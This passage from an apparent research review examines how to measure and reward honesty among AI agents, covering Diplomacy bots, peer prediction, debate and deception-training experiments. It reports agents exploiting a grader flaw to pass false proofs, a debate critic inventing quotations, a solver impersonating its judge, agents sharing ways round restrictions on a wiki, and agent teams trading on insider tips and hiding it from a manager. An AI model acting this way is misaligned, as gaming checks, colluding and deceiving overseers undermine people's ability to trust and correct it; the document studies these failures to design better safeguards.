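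Goff said in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. Players who heard it admit to an attack could believe it when it promised peace. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that messages made little difference in games between copies of Cicero. Copies that could discuss their moves gained on average only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. But copies of Cicero don't hold grudges or reward a reputation for honesty, so the result is weak evidence about games with people.

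Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked people to mark their own lies. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5.3%), but only 45 of their messages to each other (about 2.0%). The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. If so, Cicero's honesty did little to encourage others to be honest.

### Whistleblowers without power

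In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described agents that tried to stop their peers from cheating but had no way to punish them. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the researchers had set out to study collaboration, not dishonesty. They gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every accepted solution in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it and give no credit, but only the automatic grader enforced the ban.

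After 57 minutes, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false solutions pass. Its solutions went into the library, where other agents could copy the method, and within 27 minutes the group had used the flaw to pass the remaining 34 problems.

Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents used the flaw readily and another 5% did so after hesitating. Some of the second group concluded that the warning was a bluff, since false solutions were passing. Others saw that honest work was futile, because a problem left the pool as soon as anyone submitted an accepted solution. Another 24% refused to cheat and objected. They warned other agents, filed reports, proposed repairs and asked the organisers to withdraw credit, and one stopped work in protest. The other 62% never noticed the cheating.

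Whistleblowers outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. They failed because nobody was monitoring the reporting channel, and the agents couldn't dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. The agent that stopped work gave up its own chance of credit without reducing anyone else's. A Sanctioning Agent in Diplomacy, by contrast, can attack a player that breaks a contract.

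The DeepMind researchers recommend "graduated sanctioning and conflict-resolution". Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't run a comparison in which agents could block a solution. That power might not have helped, since most agents didn't notice the problem in time, and cheats could have used it against honest rivals. A sensible test would let agents suspend a disputed solution until a person checks it, and would penalize frivolous disputes.

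The case also differs from one agent lying to another, because the false solutions fooled an automatic grader and many of the agents that read them recognised them as false. Still, it shows that some agents will object to dishonesty without being told to. A benchmark could measure whether their objections make other agents more honest.

### Scoring an agent by its peers' honesty

To measure how much an agent increases its peers' honesty, researchers could first put a baseline agent in one seat of a game and record how often its peers tell it the truth when they have a reason to lie. They would then put the tested agent in the same seat, with the same peers, private information and payoffs. The tested agent's score would be how much more often the peers told it the truth than they told the baseline agent.

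The experiment by Kramár and colleagues comes close to measuring induced honesty, because it changes how many agents of each kind are in the game, but it compares their win rates. To measure induced honesty, the researchers could replace one trusting agent with a Sanctioning Agent and count how many contracts the other agents break with each of the two.

Using the same seat is important because a comparison across seats would mix the agent's influence with the strength of its position. In the games between copies of Cicero, the copy playing France gained 2.8 more supply centres than the copy playing Russia. The figures for human lies to Cicero have this weakness, since Cicero was usually winning and people may lie more to whoever is ahead.

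The peers must also be able to respond to the agent they face. A Simple Deviator ignores its contracts whatever its partner does, so even an excellent negotiator couldn't make it honest. The Learned Deviator kept its contracts because the researchers had tuned it against agents that punish. Language-model peers could learn about the tested agent over many rounds or read a record of how it treated liars in earlier games.

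Detecting a small difference in how often peers lie takes a lot of data. If peers lie in 5% of their messages to the baseline agent and 3% of those to the tested agent, researchers need about 1,500 messages to each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because messages from the same game aren't independent.

An agent could raise a badly designed score without making anyone more honest, most easily by silencing its peers. Suppose the scout from the two-road example lies to a baseline traveller on 80 of 100 lean days and tells the truth on 20. With a new traveller that cuts it off whenever it sounds evasive, the scout lies on 40 days, tells the truth on 25 and says nothing on 35. The number of lies has halved, but the traveller hears the truth on only five more days. A Binary Negotiator has a similar effect, since its peers can't break contracts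 that it refuses to make. Researchers should therefore measure truthful answers as a share of all occasions when a peer knew something useful, including those when it stayed silent.

The agent might also choose easy conversations. It could talk only to peers that share its interests, ask only questions that nobody would bother to lie about, or give its peers whatever they want so that they have nothing to gain by lying. The designers can prevent the first two by fixing the peers and the questions in advance. To catch the third, they would have to report the agent's in-game payoff alongside its score.

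Threats are harder to deal with because Sanctioning Agents use credible threats to get others to keep their word. An agent with a very large α would sacrifice its own payoff to ruin a peer over one broken promise. Its peers might become honest, but they might also reveal secrets they had a right to keep or confess to things they hadn't done. The benchmark should therefore check answers against the facts and report how the peers' payoffs change. It could also limit punishment to some multiple of the harm the lie caused.

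An agent can also frighten its peers into honesty by lying, for example by claiming it can check every statement. The researchers' warning to the mathematics agents included a similar claim, which stopped being effective once false solutions passed. The benchmark should penalize the tested agent's own lies, or it will reward deception that makes other agents honest.

Peers may also tell the tested agent the truth while lying more to everyone else, so researchers need to record what the peers tell other players. Private channels make this harder, because peers that can talk outside the recorded channels can agree to look honest inside them. Clark describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were supposed only to read the web but posted about 18,000 messages on a German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Copies of the tested model may be especially likely to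 cooperate with it, so the peers should come from several developers.

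## Scoring rules and debates that pay for truthful answers

The Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy could see every broken contract, but many answers are much harder to check. If an employer sends two agents to search a million documents for signs of fraud, it can't repeat the search to find out whether they reported honestly. It can still compare their reports, and peer prediction bases the agents' rewards on that comparison. Debate instead rewards an agent for convincing a judge that another agent is wrong.

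### The peer prediction score

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models by giving them three roles. The source is the model whose answer earns the score. The target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer, once before it sees the source's answer and once afterwards. The source's score is

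log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Here Pr(target's answer) is the expert's estimate of the probability of the target's actual answer before it sees the source's answer, and Pr(target's answer | source's answer) is its estimate afterwards. The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's easier to predict, and calculating it doesn't require the correct answer. Every model takes turns as source and target, and its final score is its average score as a source.

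Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each answer has a prior probability of 0.5, and honest answers agree 80% of the time. If the source says yes, the expert assigns a probability of 0.8 to the target saying yes and 0.2 to it saying no. The source then scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the target agrees and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The table shows the source's expected score when the target is honest.

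| Source's strategy | Agreement with the target | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 80% | +0.19 |
| Answers at random | 50% | −0.22 |
| Inverts its answer | 20% | −0.64 |

A random answer scores below zero because the expert takes it seriously and makes worse predictions as a result.

If both agents invert their answers, they still agree 80% of the time and each still expects +0.19. Even an expert that studied thousands of their answers couldn't detect this, because inverted answers follow exactly the same pattern as honest ones. The expert could detect the inversion only if one answer were more common than the other and it knew which.

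The agents can score even higher if both always say yes. Because they always agree, each scores 0.47 per question as long as the expert keeps expecting 80% agreement. An expert that learned from their answers would soon predict yes before seeing the source's answer, and the score would fall to zero. Using a fixed expert therefore allows collusion that scores more than twice as high as honesty.

### Guarantees and their assumptions

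Qiu and colleagues' first theorem applies when all the models share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The experts are also rewarded for accurate probabilities. It is then an equilibrium for every model to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. Joint inversion gives exactly the same average reward, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

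Models trained on different data won't share the same beliefs, so the second theorem assumes only that their beliefs are independent draws from one population. It guarantees that honesty is nearly an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants n and the number of experts m are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here ε is the most that a model can gain by answering dishonestly, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one model's answer can reveal about another's, and L₀ limits how far the models' beliefs can differ. A large, varied pool helps because a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs will fail with others.

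The required numbers of participants and experts can be large. In the yes-or-no example, I₀ is about 0.92. If the models' estimates of how common an answer is differ by a factor of at most 1.5, L₀ is about 0.41. Limiting the gain from dishonesty to 0.1, with 95% confidence, then takes about 840 participants and as many experts. The theorem gives a sufficient number, not the minimum, so smaller groups may also work, but it doesn't guarantee this for the groups of four participants and one expert in many of the experiments. Models from a few developers with similar training data also may not be independent draws.

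Both theorems consider one agent deviating alone, and neither covers agents that agree to lie together.

### Tests on language models

To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, which has 0.135 billion parameters. Training the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a language-model judge's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

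The researchers used 37,079 questions in 85 fields and used the correct answers only to measure the results. In a separate test of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between average scores and accuracy varied across fields, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source harms its predictions more. They found a similar pattern with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people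 during ordinary training on human feedback.

A larger expert can make the score misleading. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language-model judge |
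|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Model size alone doesn't explain when the method works. A Qwen2.5-7B expert scored the honest copy of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, higher on 81% of questions. When the participants were larger than the expert, a Qwen2.5-3B expert scored the honest copy higher on only 44% of questions. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but it means peer prediction needs some ground truth in practice.

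The experiments also confirm the vulnerability to collusion. With four participants and a 7B expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when they were a minority, but higher when they made up half the group or more. A 0.36B expert was more robust, though its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

The comparison between honest and deceptive copies comes closer to measuring honesty than the training experiment does, because the two copies know the same things and differ only in their instructions. The score doesn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. In the yes-or-no example, an honest source scores −0.92 whenever the target disagrees, the same score a liar would get. Agents that sincerely share a misconception would score well.

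### Peer elicitation games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a payment that doesn't need an expert. One model answers questions, and several others, called discriminators, mark each answer correct or incorrect. The rules divide the questions into two halves and count, for each half, how often two discriminators gave each combination of marks. The determinant of these counts is

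(both correct × both incorrect) − (only the first says correct × only the second says correct).

The payment for each pair is the product of the two determinants.

Suppose each half has ten questions. In each half, two honest discriminators both say correct on four and incorrect on four, and they disagree once in each direction. The determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, so each earns 15 × 15 = 225. A discriminator that marks everything correct gets a determinant of zero and earns nothing, even though it agrees with its peer half the time. But if one discriminator inverts every mark while its peer stays honest, the determinant is −15 in each half and the product is again 225, so lying every time earns as much as honesty. Chen and colleagues describe truthfulness as a dominant strategy, but they make an exception for this case in their proof.

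Chen and colleagues also prove that the discriminators converge to a truthful equilibrium if they adjust their marks gradually in response to payments. However, the proof only covers behaviour that stays close to a truthful starting point, so it shows that honest discriminators can stay honest under these rules, but not that dishonest ones would become honest.

In the experiments, three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each adjusted their marks over ten rounds, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The majority's accuracy rose to 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it rose to 70.7% from 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it reached only 22.5%, below the 25% that guessing would average.

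The gains probably come more from shared knowledge than from greater honesty. On ARC-Challenge, the strongest discriminator improved from 82.9% to 85.0%, while the two weaker ones rose from below 60% to about 86%. None of them had a reason to deceive, so their earlier errors were presumably honest mistakes that their peers helped correct.

### Agents that learn and payments that adapt

A truthful equilibrium is useful only if agents reach it. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents, Alice and Bob, that answer a series of yes-or-no questions and learn from their scores. Alice gains a point if her answer matches Bob's on the same question, and loses a point if it matches Bob's answer to the previous question. An agent that always says yes therefore gains nothing in the long run.

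Feng and colleagues first consider two agents without regret, meaning that in the long run neither could have earned more by sticking to any single strategy. No payment rule can guarantee that such agents answer truthfully, because they can both follow a fixed script that ignores the questions.

They then consider agents that choose strategies according to each strategy's accumulated payoff. These agents do converge, either to both telling the truth or to both inverting their answers. After a reader found a gap in the original proof, a revised version added the condition that agents stop trying inferior strategies quickly enough. Telling the truth earns no more than joint inversion, but agents become more likely to choose either strategy once both have gained from it. Models that start out mostly honest would therefore have a better chance of ending up honest.

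The right rewards also depend on what the agents believe about each other, which the designer may not know. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two agents that label pictures as cats or tigers. Each is right 90% of the time, and examining a picture takes effort worth 0.1 points. If an agent earns 1 point when the labels match and loses 1 when they don't, honest work yields 0.54 points on average after subtracting the effort, guessing yields 0, and examining the picture but lying about it yields −0.74.

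The designer could save money by cutting the stakes to 5/32 of a point, which pays an honest agent just enough to cover its effort. But if the agents are right only 80% of the time, honest work earns 0.056 points before subtracting effort, which is too little to make it worthwhile. The larger payment would still be enough, so it protects the designer against misjudging the agents' accuracy.

Han and colleagues propose a method that starts with generous payments and reduces them as the designer learns how the agents' reports are related. It needs an outside source of correct answers during an initial phase, because lies would corrupt what the designer learns. In their simulations, this phase took about 100,000 of a million rounds. They ran 1,000 simulations with three agents that always told the truth and calculated that none could have gained by lying or guessing, but the simulations didn't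 include agents that learned or tried to cheat.

The method also assumes that agents care only about the current payment. An agent that thinks ahead might misreport now to influence how the designer sets later payments. The assumption also fails if an agent has a separate reason to lie. Han and colleagues suggest their analysis might extend to such agents if everyone knows how the agents value each outcome.

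### Winning by exposing false claims

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, each can attack the other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, so telling the truth becomes the best way to win. Agents' shared interest in agreeing on a lie weakens peer prediction, but debate removes that interest because one debater's gain is the other's loss.

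*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the mixed results of early debate experiments. In the 2018 experiments, debaters helped a limited judge classify images by revealing information about them. Later studies often compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read, but the benefit shrank when the judge could read it too. Some of the gain therefore came from debaters quoting the passage, not from the judge getting better at evaluating arguments.

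Elasky and colleagues tested judges from whom no information was hidden. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic from the same model said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. It made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three pairings where it helped also involved the most capable models, so five pairings aren't enough to fully separate this explanation from general ability. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

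In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. One copy was assigned a true statement to defend, and the other a false one. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, though they still chose the false statement about two times in five. Consultancy made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy further, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

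Language-model judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of models discuss their verdicts. In panels of identical models, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs, even when the correct minority started out more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so a benchmark that uses debate should mix its judges.

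*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, in debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. When models could choose a side, they tended to choose the one that suited the judge's stated persona over the one they believed.

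### A critic that bluffs

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics. The same model played a solver and a critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

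Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. About 90% of the solver's answers contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear, and accuracy held steady after peaking at 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

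But the critic earned its reward by making the judge doubt the solver, whether or not the solver was right. Some versions of the prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but the reward eventually overrode the instruction. By the end, the critic rarely conceded and had learned to complain about trivial ambiguities in the questions.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's decisions, although the solver also resorted to capital letters and accusations. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless the rules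 restrict them.

Debate training therefore made the final answers more accurate but also taught the critic to deceive. A benchmark that recorded only the answers would miss the deception, so it should also check each debater's factual claims. Even that isn't enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to make and how to frame them.

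### When the agents have a stake in the answer

Peer prediction theory usually assumes that agents want only the payment, but agents that work for different owners may also gain or lose from what others believe. Suppose inverting an answer earns an agent 2 points elsewhere, the same amount the scout gains from a successful lie on a lean day. In the yes-or-no example, if only one agent inverts its answer, its expected score is 0.83 lower than an honest agent's, so the designer would have to pay at least 2.4 points per unit of score to make honesty worthwhile. An honest agent would then lose 2.2 points whenever its peer disagreed, which happens one time in five.

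Even large payments for agreement fail to keep reports truthful when both agents gain from the same lie. Two scouts that both want the traveller to get stuck on lean days can invert their reports on those days without discussing it. They agree as often as before, so they collect the same payments and also gain from the lie. Raising the payments makes the problem worse, because a scout that tells the truth while the other lies loses more by disagreeing. The designer should therefore compare reports from agents whose interests differ. A scout that wants the traveller to arrive every day would join in the lie only to avoid the penalty for disagreeing.

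Debate has a similar weakness. If winning is worth 1 point and both debaters would gain more than 1 point from a false verdict, the debater with the true answer does better by losing on purpose. Debate works better when the agents have opposed interests, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent arguing over whether goods are damaged. The buyer's agent has a reason to expose hidden damage, but it also has a reason to allege damage when there is none, much as the critic did in mathematics. The result therefore depends on whether the judge can check the claims.

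None of these experiments gave language models a separate reward for getting others to believe something false. In the closest test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Despite this instruction, training on the debate reward made the solver about as accurate as one with ordinary instructions. With the weakened judge, however, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training. Lying is also harder to train away when it keeps earning a reward than when the model has only been instructed to lie.

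A more direct test would tell each agent what it earns if others accept a false answer, and vary that amount while keeping the scoring payment fixed. Researchers would first check what each agent knows, as in KnownLieBench. They would need to test both agents that gain from opposite lies and agents that gain from the same lie, because a scoring rule that works when agents gain from opposite lies could still fail when they gain from the same one.

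## Training experiments that reward deception or honesty

When a developer trains a model on a benchmark, the score becomes a training reward, and the model may learn behavior the benchmark's designer did not intend. For example, debate training made a solver more accurate but also produced a critic that invented errors. Other experiments have rewarded deception directly, or rewarded speakers based on what their listeners came to believe.

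### A bonus for hiding one's role

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map. It takes two of them to move him. A red soldier tries to find the general and kill him first, and a green soldier's only goal is to cut down trees. Red can see which team everyone in view belongs to, but the others can't tell friends from enemies. The soldiers can't talk, so red can deceive only by how it moves and shoots.

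Small neural networks learned the game by reinforcement learning. In four of the eight training runs, red also earned a bonus for actions that would make the others less likely to think it was red. For each observer, the bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z).

Here π_z(a) is the probability that a soldier on team z would take action a in that situation, and P(z) is the observer's prior probability that the soldier is on team z. An observer that follows Bayes' rule would multiply its belief that the soldier is red by ρ, so the bonus is positive when that belief falls.

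At the start, a blue soldier knows that the other five are three blues, a green and a red, so it gives each a 0.2 chance of being red. Suppose a green soldier would walk towards the trees 60% of the time, and a red or blue one 10% of the time. A soldier of unknown colour would then do so 20% of the time. If red walks towards the trees, ρ is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, so the blue soldier's belief that it is red drops to 0.1 and red earns a bonus of 0.69. Suppose instead that a red soldier would fire its gun 50% of the time and the others 5%. If red fires, ρ is about 3.6, the belief rises to 0.71 and red loses 1.27.

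The red soldier can't observe what the others have seen or believe, so a second network estimated this during training. The researchers then discarded that network, which means the trained soldier makes its deceptive moves without an explicit estimate of anyone's beliefs.

Aitchison and colleagues report average scores instead of win rates. Red scores 10 points for killing the general, −10 if blue rescues him and 5 if time runs out. Its average rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. Red must therefore have avoided defeat in 6% to 9% of games without the bonus and 14% to 19% with it, depending on how many games ran out of time. The improvement appeared only at the end of training.

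The effect on beliefs is less certain. Blue soldiers gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.707 when red had no bonus and 0.617 when it did, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlap. Aitchison and colleagues point out that 0.617 is worse than the 0.659 a soldier would get by relying on the team sizes alone, but both intervals include 0.659.

Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, although hiding its role should have helped it reach the general. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful than they expected or too hard to discover. Green, however, learned to disguise its role without any bonus. The researchers suspect this was because red had begun to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. A designer therefore can't tell from the payoffs alone which agents will learn to deceive.

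### Rewards for changing what listeners believe

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) rewarded crewmates for helping each other identify the impostor in a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. After each message, the researchers polled every living crewmate on whom it would vote for and recorded the probability it assigned to the true impostor. A crewmate's reward for speaking was the change in the sum of these probabilities. For example, if three crewmates went from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5 each, the speaker earned 0.7. The impostor's reward was the same change with the opposite sign. The researchers also trained the crewmates to identify the impostor from what they had seen and heard.

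The trained crewmates won twice as often as crewmates that had learned only from the game's own rewards. Most of the gain came from learning to listen, since the reward for speaking added relatively little. When the researchers trained impostors specifically to beat them, the crewmates still won 51% to 56% of games.

But the crewmates also learned to lie, often inventing evidence to get the true impostor voted out, and the reward encouraged this. Suppose a crewmate thinks there is a 60% chance that Green is the impostor and a 40% chance that Blue is, and three listeners consider the two equally likely. If the crewmate reports its doubts honestly and the listeners become 60% confident that it is Green, its expected reward is 3 × (0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.06. If it falsely claims to have seen Green kill someone and the listeners become 90% confident, its expected reward is four times as high,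 at 3 × (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.24.

Rewarding the change in the logarithm of each probability, as peer prediction does, would remove the gain from exaggeration. The honest report would then earn 0.06 on average, and the invented sighting would lose 0.87. But a crewmate with good reason to be 90% sure could still invent a sighting, because the reward depends only on what listeners believe about the impostor.

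Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, track a listener's beliefs about several facts at once. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs from the conversation. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n,

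where φ lists the true features as ones and zeros, b₀ and bₙ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the conversation, and n is the number of messages from the seller. The bars mean the sum of the differences across all the features.

Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on every feature, a total distance of 2.5 from the truth. The house is small and has no garage, but the seller says it is spacious and has a garage. If the buyer's belief in each claim rises to 0.9, the distance grows to 3.3, which gives a misalignment of 0.2 over four messages. If the seller avoids both subjects, the misalignment is zero. If the seller admits both faults and the buyer's beliefs fall to 0.1, the misalignment is −0.2. Training against this measure therefore rewards disclosure, whereas a ban on false statements would treat silence and disclosure alike. However, because the measure divides by the number of messages,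 a seller can reduce the misalignment from a lie by sending more of them.

The measure matched people's judgements of deception better than four alternatives did, with a correlation of 0.79 across 60 conversations. It doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes, but a buyer who wants accurate beliefs may not care about the difference.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reduce belief misalignment, and compared it with other sellers. The scores below run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means the buyer ended up as far from the truth as before.

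| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 78% compared with the Instruct model, or 74% compared with the model that training started from. The task reward fell by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues say the method did not significantly sacrifice task performance. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations reduced misalignment less but kept the task reward at 0.52.

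Ordinary instruction training did not reliably make the models more honest. In the house task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's misalignment rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after instruction training. In the nutrition advice task, its misalignment fell from 0.52 to 0.33. The instruction-trained model may have been better at pursuing whatever goal it had, and the seller's goal was to get the buyer to visit the house.

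### False claims that nobody rewarded

Many developers will train agents to win customers without thinking about honesty. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The prompts told them to stay truthful. For each item, 20 simulated people each chose between two messages, and the researchers then fine-tuned the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

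The table shows the percentage of messages that a GPT-4o judge flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
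| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

False claims increased in five of the six rows, but most of the increases are small. If each rate covers one message per test item (1,024 in total), Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. In the same task, Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57, even though its posts became more popular.

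El and Zou's headline figures overstate the link between winning and lying. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained only on winning messages, and the rise comes from Llama trained on reasons as well. Qwen made more false sales pitches after training on winning messages, but its sales barely changed.

The results still show that a model can become less truthful when nobody rewards lying. Training teaches the model to imitate everything in a winning message, including any false details. The results don't show whether those details helped the messages win. Audiences may like specific messages, and a model that writes more specifically will invent more details by mistake. El and Zou could check this by removing the false claim from a winning pitch and asking the audience to choose again. Like the simulated audiences, people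 preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

### Whether honesty carries over to other tasks

The main objection to rewarding deception in a benchmark is that models might learn to deceive in other tasks too. Several experiments have tested whether rewarding honesty in one task makes models more honest in others.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of three agents that manage a company's investments. One gathers information, one recommends a strategy, and one decides and reports to a manager. The team receives a tip about a secret merger, and trading on it would be illegal. Across seven models, teams traded on the tip in 68% of runs, compared with 35% for single agents. In 62% of runs, the team also hid the reason for the trade and kept hiding it when the manager asked directly.

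The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. Persistent deception by teams fell to 30%. In a further stage, each model wrote answers to more honesty prompts and was trained to bring its probabilities for each next word closer to those of a smaller model that had already had honesty training. This reduced persistent deception to 15%. The models lost at most about 3 percentage points on standard tests of mathematics and knowledge.

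Honesty training carried over to an unfamiliar task, but mostly by discouraging the illegal trade. Teams that traded on the tip gave deceptive reports 91% of the time before training (62 of every 68) and still did so 86% of the time afterward (32 of every 37). Some training examples also resembled the test, in that they taught models to admit earlier dishonesty when questioned. The teams deceived a manager, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would also be more honest with each other.

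Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported wider effects in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness to an otherwise ordinary mix. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, including tests of deception, than a model trained with the same computing power. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception on other topics. But the researchers trained several traits together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding honesty.

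*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Results on two other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or these newer models had less room to improve. How far honesty spreads probably depends on both the model and the data.

### Whether deception carries over from games

El and Zou cite experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on a narrow set of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in unrelated settings. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention the same effect after training on insecure code or bad medical advice. Deceptive games differ from these examples because players in Werewolf expect lies, while someone who asks for code doesn't expect it to contain a security hole.

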